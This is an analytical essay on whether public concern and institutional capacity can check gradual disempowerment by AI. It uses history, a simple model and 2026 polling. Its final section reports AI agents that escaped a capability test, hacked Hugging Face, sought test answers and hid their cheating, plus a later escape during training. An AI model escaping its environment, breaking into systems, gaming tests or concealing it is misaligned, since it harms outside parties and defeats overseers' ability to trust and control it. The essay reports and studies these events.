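One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes Kulveit's example of the British crown, objecting that kings did not lose power smoothly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II tried again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted far less power. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up most of their remaining power at Parliament's request, but only after these events. The commenter thinks the equivalent would be AI systems taking some countries by force while others surrender, which resembles an ordinary takeover.

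According to a further comment, ideas were also partly responsible. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them were sincerely persuaded. This is closer to the worry that AI-made culture will persuade people to hand over power. The commenter sees a difference, however, because the French court put up with Voltaire when few people were as witty, whereas AI could make good writing cheap for every side. If groups that want people to stay in charge paid for one percent of AI-made content, their share might be as engaging as the rest.

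Another participant thinks the role of kings changed. Medieval kings depended on their lords, who needed a royal court to settle their disputes. When kings gathered absolute power, they weakened the reason for having a king. This account partly supports Kulveit, since the crown lost power after others stopped needing what it did.

Kings saw that they were losing power and still failed to stop it, which matters more for the question of correction than the violence does. Charles I knew who was taking his power and had an army to fight them, but he lost. Still, the episode shows that a group in decline may resist early and loudly, in which case people would notice the process.

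### More money, research and time

Growth could also give correcting agents more resources. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which the government collects 30. Automation multiplies output by five, but the new income is hard to tax, and the government's share of all income falls from 30 percent to 10. Revenue still rises from 30 units to 50, and a regulator with a fixed share of the budget could hire two thirds more people at the old wages. But private income rises from 70 units to 450, which takes it from a little over twice the government's revenue to nine times, so the regulator is weaker relative to those it regulates even though its budget has grown.

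Davidson thinks governments could easily tax AI income at more than 50%. He sketches a scheme in which the state gives everyone money from those taxes, requires them to invest it, and lets them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on new redistribution every year. A reply in the thread compares taxing AI with taxing companies, which can blur the lines between consumption, trade, employment and investment. The scheme would have to start while citizens could still get it passed.

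Funding sometimes rises quickly after a shock. According to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Warning shots*, the budget of the National Science Foundation, an American research funder, tripled by 1959 after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Americans already knew about Soviet science, but the launch made them see what it meant. The essay adds that the facts about AI risk are widely available and have so far done little to disturb people's complacency. If funding follows shocks more readily than forecasts, a process that produces no such shock may not attract it in time.

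The research argument is stronger in one respect, because AI labour could make research cheap even if public budgets grew slowly. Davidson's hope that millions of AIs will do alignment research depends on this. But he also makes the case for the opposing view, in which the problem gets harder as AI systems become more capable, while a shrinking share of the economy works on it.

If machines do most of the work, people may also have more free time, which they could use to study policy or organise. But time alone gives them no leverage. If Bonomi is right that people learn to judge policy partly through their jobs, those who stop working may lose some of that ability as well as their wages.

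### Resistance before the event

Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* adds social mechanisms that could redirect the process. People respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is accurate. In his example, customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to disempower them may resist before it does. He cites reactance, the psychological finding that people who feel a freedom is threatened become motivated to restore it.

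He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such responses become strong enough to redirect how AI is developed or used. It can come before the technical breakthrough that people fear, and may prevent it. The idea resembles Schubert's self-defeating prediction, but adds conflict and institutions to explain how a belief turns into action.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. Compared with the United States, the European Union has stronger traditions of market regulation and workers' rights, and the Chinese Communist Party controls the economy more tightly. If he is right, disempowerment might not spread everywhere at once. A country that kept its capacity to correct could then serve as an example, or even give a weaker country the outside help it needs.

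His historical examples only partly support the optimists. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. These revolts show that people resist, but he acknowledges that their direct effect was often short-lived. He thinks today's affected workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled. He also expects a rival group of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and businesses depend on AI and who would have money to defend it. As AI spread, this group would grow along with the number of opponents.

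Jedlička accepts that resistance can fail. A government that suppresses a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and societies that survived earlier technologies cannot assume they will be as lucky with AI.

### Seeing the harm, finding its cause and acting

The optimistic case depends on people seeing the harm, and they may miss it even if it develops slowly. Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, and gradual disempowerment clearly avoids only one of them, a disaster that arrives too fast. It may still be hard to observe, or too dull to compete with immediate concerns. Thermostatic opinion is the public's tendency to want more policy when it thinks there is too little, but people cannot respond this way to a loss they do not notice.

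People also have to connect the harm with its cause. Jedlička observes that when companies lay off staff, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was responsible. Voters might blame a trade deal for losses that AI caused, or blame AI for a downturn that had other causes. Visible suffering would then produce concern but lead to the wrong remedy. Some causes become clear only once a society depends on them, as happened with fossil fuels.

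Even well-informed concern has to lead to action, and optimists offer the least evidence that it will. They give good reasons to expect stronger motivation and perhaps a larger budget, but people also need the means to act, such as votes that change policy or labor they can withhold. Schubert's remaining conditions for sleepwalking are conflicts or free-riding that people cannot overcome, and problems that prove technically harder than they first seemed. He cites climate change as an example of both free-riding and low salience. Its cause has been known for decades, and governments still argue over who should pay to stop it.

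## Where the two views part, with a simple model

Davidson and Kulveit agree on more than their exchange suggests. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson grants that most people could lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene today. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and their answer, "Not necessarily", allows that people might.

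Both sides can therefore accept that as AI takes over more of what people do, concern rises and people lose some of their capacity to correct. They disagree about how fast each of these happens. Kulveit and colleagues expect capacity to fall a long way, and they expect harms that people cannot easily recognise in advance, which would delay concern. Davidson expects people to catch on sooner and expects at least some of them to keep their power.

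David Collingridge described a similar trade-off for technology in general in 1980. Early on, people can easily change a technology but cannot foresee why they should. By the time they can, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes the related point that early action on little information may prevent a harm that later, better-informed action cannot. In Collingridge's dilemma, change becomes harder over time, and pessimists about AI add that the people who would have to make the change are getting weaker. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable.

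### Concern multiplied by capacity

A small model makes the disagreement precise. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it against data.

Let *a* be the share of work and decisions that AI handles, from 0 to 1. Concern runs from 0, when nobody minds, to 1, when people are as alarmed as they could be. Capacity also runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the capacity that correcting agents have before AI takes over any work.

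push for correction = concern × capacity

Correction succeeds when the push reaches 0.20. If either a society's capacity or its concern is at its maximum, the other must be at least a fifth of its maximum.

- Case 1, prompt concern and full loss. Concern equals *a* and capacity equals 1 − *a*. The push reaches 0.20 at *a* = 0.28, peaks at 0.25 halfway through, and falls below 0.20 again after *a* = 0.72.
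- Case 2, late concern and full loss. Capacity falls as before, but concern is only *a* − 0.2 (and zero until *a* passes 0.2). The push peaks at 0.16, so correction never succeeds.
- Case 3, late concern and half loss. Concern is just as late, but capacity falls only half as far, to 1 − 0.5*a*. Correction becomes possible at *a* = 0.46 and stays possible.

| Share done by AI (*a*) | Push in case 1 | Push in case 2 | Push in case 3 |
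|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

With prompt concern and full loss, the critical threshold is *a* = 0.72. Concern is still rising at that point, so the public is most alarmed when it can no longer do anything about the cause. Someone who followed only opinion polls would think correction was becoming more likely the whole time.

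Even a short lag in concern sharply limits when correction is possible if people end up losing all their capacity. If concern lags by 0.1, correction is possible only between *a* = 0.50 and *a* = 0.60, and any lag above about 0.11 rules it out. Optimists therefore need to show that concern rises early, because it may otherwise rise too late to help.

Pessimists have a similar burden. Even with concern lagging by 0.2, people who keep a quarter of their capacity can still correct the process at the end. They have to end up with less than about a seventh for correction never to become possible. With these numbers, pessimists have to show that people lose nearly all of their capacity, not just some of it.

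### How long the window lasts

Suppose *a* rises evenly from 0 to 1. With prompt concern and full loss, correction is possible for about 45 percent of the process. If the process takes 20 years, this period begins in the sixth year and lasts about nine years, which is enough for at least two elections in a country with four-year terms. If the process takes five years, the period lasts a little over two years. The chance that a regular election falls within it is only about 56 percent, and a government elected near its end would have hardly any time to legislate.

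Assuming that *a* rises evenly probably overstates the time available for correction. Many technologies spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. If *a* follows this kind of logistic curve, going from 1 to 99 percent in the same 20 years, it rises fastest through the middle, where correction is possible. The nine-year window then shrinks to about four years, or one electoral term.

A delay in noticing also matters more when the process is fast. The lag of 0.11 that rules out correction under full loss is about two years of an evenly rising 20-year process, but six months of a five-year one. A public inquiry that alarmed people after a year would be soon enough in the slower process but not in the faster one.

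Legal scholars call legal institutions' inability to keep up with technology the "pacing problem". According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many risks of generative AI became apparent only once the systems were in wide use. But slow institutions do not always fail. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between important changes to an AI system with the time it takes to assess them and respond. They point out that existing restrictions may already cover a change, and that developers can postpone a release until the response is ready. In the model, a pause while the window is open extends it by the length of the pause, though imposing one already requires some capacity to correct.

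### What the model leaves out

The model treats society's capacity to correct as a single quantity, but voters, regulators, workers and experts may lose theirs at different rates. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, stress that one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Suppose half of society's capacity belongs to workers, who lose all of it, and half to voters, who lose half of theirs. If either group can act for both, total capacity falls to a quarter of its original level, and correction is barely possible from *a* = 0.53 to the end, even with concern lagging by 0.2. If correction needs both groups, it never succeeds, because it is limited by the workers' capacity. Correction in this example therefore depends on whether voters can stand in for unions that have lost their power to strike.

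Resistance to correction may also grow, since companies that gain from automation can spend more on lobbying. If the push needed for correction rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.40 as *a* goes from 0 to 1, prompt concern is no longer enough to save a society that loses all its capacity. If concern comes late and the society loses half its capacity, correction becomes possible at *a* = 0.80 instead of 0.46.

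Growing resources work in the opposite direction. If AI tools steadily increased what people could do with their remaining capacity, doubling it by the end, there would be a window from about *a* = 0.45 to 0.82 even with late concern and full loss. The window would still close, because doubling has no effect once no capacity remains.

Capacity may also fall unevenly. Park, Kim and Han (2026) use two linked equations to model human skill and how much people delegate to AI in *The enrichment paradox*. People in the model learn by practising the tasks they still do, need some existing skill to learn more, and forget as they delegate. In the simulations, average skill stays above 80 percent of its maximum until AI is about 80 percent as good as an expert. It drops to 59 percent when AI reaches 85 percent of expert level, and to 16 percent at 90 percent. Someone who has lost almost all skill recovers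 it extremely slowly, even after the AI is gone.

The evidence for that cliff is thin. Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting in each of four fields to match a single measured decline, so the match cannot test the theory. They also compare the model with mathematics scores from 15 countries, but those data measure internet use rather than AI use. By their conversion of benchmark scores, GPT-4 was past the danger point in March 2023. There has been no general collapse since then, but this does not refute their curve, because it gives the level at which skill eventually settles.

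A late collapse in capacity might help correction. Suppose capacity stayed intact until *a* = 0.85 and then vanished. People whose concern lagged by 0.2 could still act from *a* = 0.40 to 0.85. That window is as long as the one people with prompt concern would have under a steady decline, but it would close with less warning.

Another simplification is that people's actions don't affect the rise in *a* until the push is strong enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios for extrapolating trends while assuming that people's attitudes won't change. A strike or a consumer revolt that failed to reverse automation might still slow it down, giving later attempts more time.

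Nobody knows the present value of *a* either. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Without such figures, a government could not tell whether the window had opened.

### Why multiply

These results depend heavily on the assumption that concern and capacity multiply. If they add instead, prompt concern exactly offsets the lost capacity, and the sum stays at 1 throughout. With late concern, the sum never falls below 0.8 under full loss, or below 0.9 under half loss, where it ends at 1.3. If the sum needed for correction were 0.8 or less, there would be no windows, because correction would succeed throughout in all three cases. It would succeed on the first day, before anyone was concerned, and at the end of the first case, when people are fully alarmed but have no capacity left.

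That is hard to believe, which is the best reason to multiply. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, all of which have to work. People who sense a problem perfectly but cannot intervene have no control over it. The English aristocrats whom Duvenaud described to Wilbin were in much the same position, since they could see what was happening to them but could do little to stop it.

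Adding still makes sense for some parts of the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki note that safeguards can sometimes compensate for one another, but that in other cases the failure of a critical safeguard allows harm that improvements elsewhere cannot prevent. The capacities of different agents may add, since a strong regulator may well make up for a weak union. But a union's anger is much less likely to make up for having no members whom the employer needs.

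Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that putting two unrelated measures on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable, and that applies fully here. The model can show which quantities matter, but their sizes can only come from evidence, and the results depend on them. If correction needed a push of only 0.15, late concern with full loss would have a window from *a* = 0.50 to 0.70. If it needed more than 0.25, even prompt concern would fail under full loss.

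### The questions that evidence has to answer

Six questions follow from the model and its omissions.

1. Does concern follow the harm, and how late? Optimists gain if people become worried soon after AI begins to cost them jobs or influence, and want more policy as a result. If worry comes only after most of the loss, or attaches itself to the wrong cause, late concern is the better description. Polls that show high worry at a single date settle little, because the lag is what counts.

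2. Do attention and alarm become action? The model simply assumes that concern produces a push in proportion to capacity. Binding rules, larger inspection budgets and withdrawn products after an incident would support that assumption, especially if they outlast the headlines. Hearings and promises alone would count against the optimists. They would not prove the pessimists right, though, because an institution that fails to act may have been just as ineffective before AI.

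3. Does leverage depend on being needed? Pessimists would expect governments that need little from their citizens to listen to them less, and unions to lose disputes once employers can replace the strikers. If votes, legal rights and organised membership keep their force where the economic need has gone, capacity falls only part of the way. Under late concern, that is the difference between never being able to correct the process and always being able to later on.

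4. Does competence survive reliance on AI? The relevant test is how well people work, and how well they catch the AI's mistakes, after months of using it. A lasting decline among experienced staff would favour the pessimists. A decline that disappears after some practice would favour the optimists, provided that somebody still arranges the practice.

5. Can correcting agents get independent evidence? If regulators and journalists regularly find faults by their own means, they can raise the alarm early and know what to fix. If they have to ask AI systems, or the companies that sell them, whether those systems are reliable, they face epistemic circularity: the source vouches for itself. Concern then comes later and capacity is lower, so a bad result here would hurt the optimistic case twice.

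6. Can AI tools make up the loss? It is not enough for a tool to help a union or a regulator, because the employer or company on the other side may have a better one. Optimists need tools that help correcting agents more than their opponents, and they need them in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI may be able to disrupt a society's collective reasoning before anyone can use AI to govern such disruption competently. If useful tools arrive only after people have lost the power to insist on using them, they will not reopen the window.

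## Whether public concern rises with visible harm

The optimistic case for correction depends on public concern rising early and turning into demand for policy. For decades, political scientists have studied how this demand changes, mostly using data on government spending. A leading account, which compares the public to a thermostat, suggests that voters notice what governments do, but it gives less support to the idea that people demand more action as a harm grows.

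### The public as a thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, builds on how pollsters ask about spending. They rarely ask how much a government should spend on defence. They ask whether it spends too much, too little or about the right amount, so the answer depends both on how much a person wants and on how much there already is:

R = P* − P

R is the public's relative preference, or demand for more policy. P* is the level of policy the public would like, taken as the preference of the median person, and P is the level it has. Wlezien assumes only that some people want more policy than others, not that they have exact levels in mind.

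Suppose AI regulation is measured from 0 to 100, the public wants 70, and the law provides 40, so R is 30. If parliament passes a modest law that raises P to 50, R drops to 20, and fewer people tell pollsters that the government does too little, even though the public still wants 70. If the harm also grew that year, and people noticed and raised their preferred level to 75, R would be 25, which is still lower than before the law. Demand for more regulation falls whenever policy rises by more than the preferred level does, even if the harm is getting worse.

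### Where the pattern holds

Wlezien tested the model on United States federal budgets from 1977 to 1991. He measured net support for more spending as the percentage of people who said the government spent "too little" minus the percentage who said "too much". When Congress raised defence appropriations by 1 percent after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points. He could not directly observe how much defence spending people wanted, so he used Americans' net dislike of the Soviet Union as a proxy. A ten-point rise in net dislike added 6.6 points to net support in the same year and another 6 the next. The model fits the defence figures closely, but they cover only 15 years.

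The response was much weaker for social spending, which covered cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. A 1 percent rise in total social spending lowered demand for more spending by 0.18 points, a fifteenth of the figure for defence. When Wlezien looked at the five programmes one at a time, he found a reliable response only for welfare. He suggests that people may hear that a president cut "social programs" but seldom learn what happened to a particular budget. Better educated people responded more than others to changes in social spending, whereas people at all levels of education responded to changes in defence spending.

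Soroka and Wlezien extended the work to Canada and the United Kingdom in *Degrees of Democracy*. In that book's chapter *Public Responsiveness Explored* (2012), they call the public's response to policy "pervasive", but Soroka (2017) notes that the public doesn't respond in every country or on every subject. To respond, the public needs clear and accurate information about policy changes, which is harder to get in federal systems because several governments act at once.

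Most people learn about national policy from the news. In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien report that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of where national policy is heading. They also find that the public as a whole responds, not just its best-informed members.

AI regulation is probably harder for the public to follow than defence. Wlezien chose budgets because Congress sets them every year in dollars. AI policy in the United States consists of state laws, presidential orders and promises by companies, and there is no annual total that would let citizens check whether there is more of it than last year. If the public responds to AI policy as it does to a single social programme, it may hardly react when governments regulate more or less.

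### How demand can cool while the harm continues

The thermostat equation has no term for harm, so harm can raise demand only by raising P*, the public's preferred level of policy, and only if people perceive the harm. Americans' preferred level of defence spending, for example, followed how they felt about the Soviet Union, which need not have matched the military danger.

People also respond to decisions more than to results. Wlezien found that the public reacted to the money Congress voted for but did not react separately to the money agencies later spent. By analogy, announcing an AI inspectorate could lower demand for regulation years before it inspected anything. A voluntary pledge, like the one technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026, could have the same effect if journalists treat it as regulation.

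Some harms may even reduce how much government action the public wants. In the same study, support for social spending fell when people became more pessimistic about business. A ten-point drop in an index of business expectations lowered support by about 1.5 points, and roughly half of that came back the following year. If AI destroyed many jobs and people expected hard times, the same pattern would mean less support for programmes that help the unemployed. The effect is small and was measured in a period without mass automation of office work, so it may not apply to AI. But it is evidence against assuming that economic hardship always makes the public want more help from the state.

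Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, was more pessimistic, arguing that public alarm about most domestic problems depends less on real conditions than on a cycle of rising interest and growing boredom. At first only specialists and campaigners care, although conditions are usually worse then than when the public takes notice. Then something alarms people, and they become enthusiastic about solving the problem. Their interest declines once they realise what a solution would cost, and afterwards it returns only now and then. On this account, public alarm is often a poor guide to when a problem is at its worst.

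*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested Downs's idea of the cycle on American government, reports that organisational activity peaks when public concern is greatest or immediately afterwards. An agency that a government sets up at the peak could still be working after most people have lost interest.

The history of environmental opinion fits both accounts. According to *Attitudes Toward the Environment*, a book about 25 years of American polls, few people were engaged with the issue in the early 1960s, but nearly everyone was by the early 1970s. Many new laws, regulations and court decisions followed. Americans remained committed to protecting the environment but no longer saw the problem as urgent, and they had little desire for further costly measures.

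On the thermostat account, demand fell because the government had acted. Downs would add that people got bored and noticed how much the measures cost. Telling the accounts apart would require seeing how the public responds when a government weakens its rules. On the thermostat account, people would ask for stronger rules again, provided they could tell that the rules were weaker, whereas on Downs's account they might not react until the next shock. For a slow process like gradual disempowerment, an inadequate early law would do more damage under Downs's account, because it could use up a rare period of public attention.

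### American concern about AI since 2021

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contains the best long survey series on AI, based on a question that has kept the same wording for six years. It gives the percentages of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

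| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| 2022 | 15 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| 2023 | 10 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| 2024 | 11 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| 2025 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| 2026 | 9 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

Nearly all the rise in overall concern came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that only 18 percent of adults used ChatGPT in 2023. Concern rose before most adults had tried the product, which favours the optimists. Many of the people who became worried that year may never have used it, though these figures don't prove that.

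Concern then stayed level for three years while ChatGPT use rose to 44 percent and the systems became far more capable. If concern simply followed the spread of AI, it should have kept rising. The harms may not yet have been visible to most people, or those inclined to worry may have already become concerned in 2023.

The steady total also includes opposite trends in two age groups. Concern has risen by 26 points since 2022 among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points since 2023 among people aged 50 to 64. These groups are small, so their figures are less precise than those for the whole sample, but both changes are large and continued over several surveys.

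Pew's interviews took place in June 2026, before most of that summer's incidents and the public warnings from AI companies. Surveys from the autumn give a mixed picture:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That had hardly changed since March.
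- Among American workers, 27 percent worried that technology could make their job obsolete, according to Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. This was seven points more than a year earlier.
- YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026. Concern about that outcome rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and was flat among conservatives, at 45 and then 44 percent.

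These questions measure different things, so the answers needn't change together. People can become more afraid for their jobs, or for humanity, without changing their view of how AI affects daily life.

The split between liberals and conservatives makes coordination harder. Wlezien cites research showing that different groups of Americans usually change their minds in the same direction, which gives politicians a clear signal. Fear of extinction from AI has not followed this pattern. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

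### Support for regulation, and how much it counts

Most Americans support AI regulation in principle. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten told the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Each result comes from a single point in time, so neither can show whether demand for regulation rose as AI spread.

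The closest thing to a trend is a fall in trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2026. Democrats overtook Republicans as the more sceptical party. The figures fit two readings. A thermostatic public might lose confidence after a government withdraws rules, as President Trump did in 2025, and then demand more rules. But people who no longer expect the government to regulate AI well may also stop asking it to.

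Salience is different from concern. An issue is salient when people think of it unprompted and let it affect how they vote. Pollsters usually measure this by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. The poll questions discussed above all mention AI, so they don't measure salience. A voter could express alarm in response to every one of them and still choose a candidate because of rent or petrol prices. In a recession, more people might name the economy instead of AI as the most important problem, even if nobody had become less worried about AI.

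Wlezien found this kind of competition in Americans' spending preferences. When a greater Soviet threat made them want more defence spending, their support for social programmes fell, but changes in their support for social programmes had no measurable effect on how much defence spending they wanted. A war or an epidemic could similarly draw public concern away from AI even if the harm from AI had not lessened.

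The simple model of correction, in which the push is concern multiplied by capacity, shows why salience matters. If concern stayed at half its maximum, the push would start at 0.50, above the required 0.20, so correction would be possible from the first day. Even if people eventually lost all their capacity, the push would stay above 0.20 until AI did 60 percent of all work and decisions. Yet the American president has resisted slowing AI down, although most of the public thinks it is developing too fast. Either public concern affects politics much less than the polls suggest, or correction needs a push much stronger than 0.20.

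### Which harms people have in mind

People can be very worried about AI and still want remedies that do nothing about lost influence. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which people rated several possible consequences separately. These are the percentages who saw a "high risk" of each:

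| Possible consequence | High risk (%) |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73 |
| Many jobs disappear | 65 |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62 |
| Economic inequality grows | 54 |
| Humanity becomes extinct | 33 |

Of the five items, the loss of people's ability to decide for themselves comes closest to gradual disempowerment, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents rated it a high risk. This is better for the optimists than one might expect for such an abstract worry. But the item is about personal dependence, and someone who makes every decision without help can still lose influence because employers and governments no longer need her. None of the items covers that kind of loss. Growing inequality is closer to it in some ways, but 66 percent of Democrats saw a high risk there, compared with 36 percent of Republicans.

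Fear for jobs is widespread, but people worry more about jobs in the country as a whole than about their own. Pew Research Center found that 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Only 27 percent of workers told Gallup that technology might make their own job obsolete, though the questions also differ in wording and time span. The ABC poll shows a similar gap, with 57 percent saying AI was bad for society and half saying it was good for them personally. This is roughly the pattern one would expect in relative disempowerment, where people's own lives may stay comfortable while their influence shrinks.

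People worry more about crime and misuse than about machines acting on their own. Hacking is first on the ABC list, and Gottfried and colleagues report that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Strict laws against AI-assisted hacking and data theft might address much of this concern while leaving companies as free as before to replace their staff.

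Poll results about rogue AI systems depend heavily on how the question is worded. A third of Americans told ABC that extinction was a high risk, but 73 percent told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. The gap need not mean that anyone changed their mind, because a person can be concerned about something she thinks is unlikely. To show that concern is rising, polls need to ask the same question each time.

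### Whether people get used to it

The optimists' case would be weaker if people worried less about AI as they came to rely on it, because concern would then be lowest among those with the most to lose from giving it up. Adults under 30 provide some evidence against this. They use AI more than older adults do, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 percent of them expected it to harm society, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over. The first table also shows their concern growing fastest.

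However, age is a poor proxy for chatbot use. Suppose 70 percent of young adults use chatbots and all of the other 30 percent are worried. Since 55 percent of young adults are worried overall, worried users would make up the remaining 25 percent of young adults, which is only 36 percent of young users. This is an extreme case, but it shows that most young adults could be worried even if most young users were not. Young people may also worry more for reasons unrelated to use, such as having a whole career ahead of them.

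Thirty percent of all adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users report a gain. The fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 could also be a sign of habituation, although they may simply have found the early alarm exaggerated.

To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they used AI until they relied on it every day, and compare them with similar people who did not start using it. Pew Research Center may be able to make part of this comparison because it draws its respondents from a standing panel. Concern did not fall as chatbot use rose from a third of adults in 2024 to about half in 2026, which rules out strong habituation across the country as a whole.

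### Causes and costs

Polls like these rarely show why opinion changed. ChatGPT appeared shortly before the 2023 jump, but so did extensive news coverage and several public warnings from scientists, either of which could have alarmed people who had never used it. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey that Public First carried out for Politico from 13 to 15 September, while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news. More than half the respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Without answers to the same question from a quieter month, nobody can say how much of this was a reaction to the headlines. Online surveys may also include some answers written by AI.

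The polls also don't show what people would give up. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but a slowdown would affect companies first. Support looks weaker when the measure is more drastic. In the Public First survey, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development, 31 percent wanted it to continue and the rest did not know. Most Americans also told AP-NORC that it was highly important to grow the economy. A better test would ask people whether they would accept a specific rule if it meant that their wages rose more slowly or they lost a tool they use at work. Downs would expect many of them to lose interest once they were told of such losses.

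Worried people may also do nothing because they see no way to act. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take over his route, told the AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His remark doesn't show how many others feel the same, but if the public did, surveys could show concern for years without people putting any pressure on the government.

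## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 led to correction

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for other developers. People can worry about AI for years without acting until an incident prompts them. How governments and AI companies responded in the four and a half months after the break-in is rare evidence of whether alarm about AI leads to action.

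### How an event becomes a law

Political scientists call a shock of this kind a focusing event. Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, he defines a focusing event as one that does or could do harm, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers almost simultaneously. The timing matters because it gives officials no head start to play down the harm.

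Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes three conditions for new policy. People must see the situation as a problem that policymakers can solve. Somebody must have a workable proposal ready. The politics must be favourable, perhaps because of an election, a shift in public mood or a campaign by organised groups. A focusing event mostly helps with the first condition, so it isn't enough by itself.

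Birkland found that outrage over the Exxon Valdez tanker spill off Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to less change because its effects were intangible and politicians were already polarised. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he reports that most focusing events change which issues dominate their field, and that organised groups then try to expand or contain the issue.

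Getting an issue onto the agenda is a much weaker result than passing a new law. A later review, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, describes events as opening a window for intensive discussion but only for "potential policy change". In a workshop paper, Birkland (2018) is cautious about the idea that events speed up policies that address the real problem.

Like Three Mile Island, the Hugging Face breach did little visible damage. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests they were taking. But members of both parties in Congress wanted to respond, so polarisation was less of an obstacle than it had been for nuclear power.

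### July to December 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models, acting as agents, were active from 9 to 13 July. They escaped the test environment and, in the view of Hugging Face's investigators, searched for the answers to the test. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible.

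On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the federal government order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful AI systems.

By 18 August, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Eight days later, it published an account that called the breach a "warning shot". Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the tests.

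*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour. On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped, this time during a training run, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

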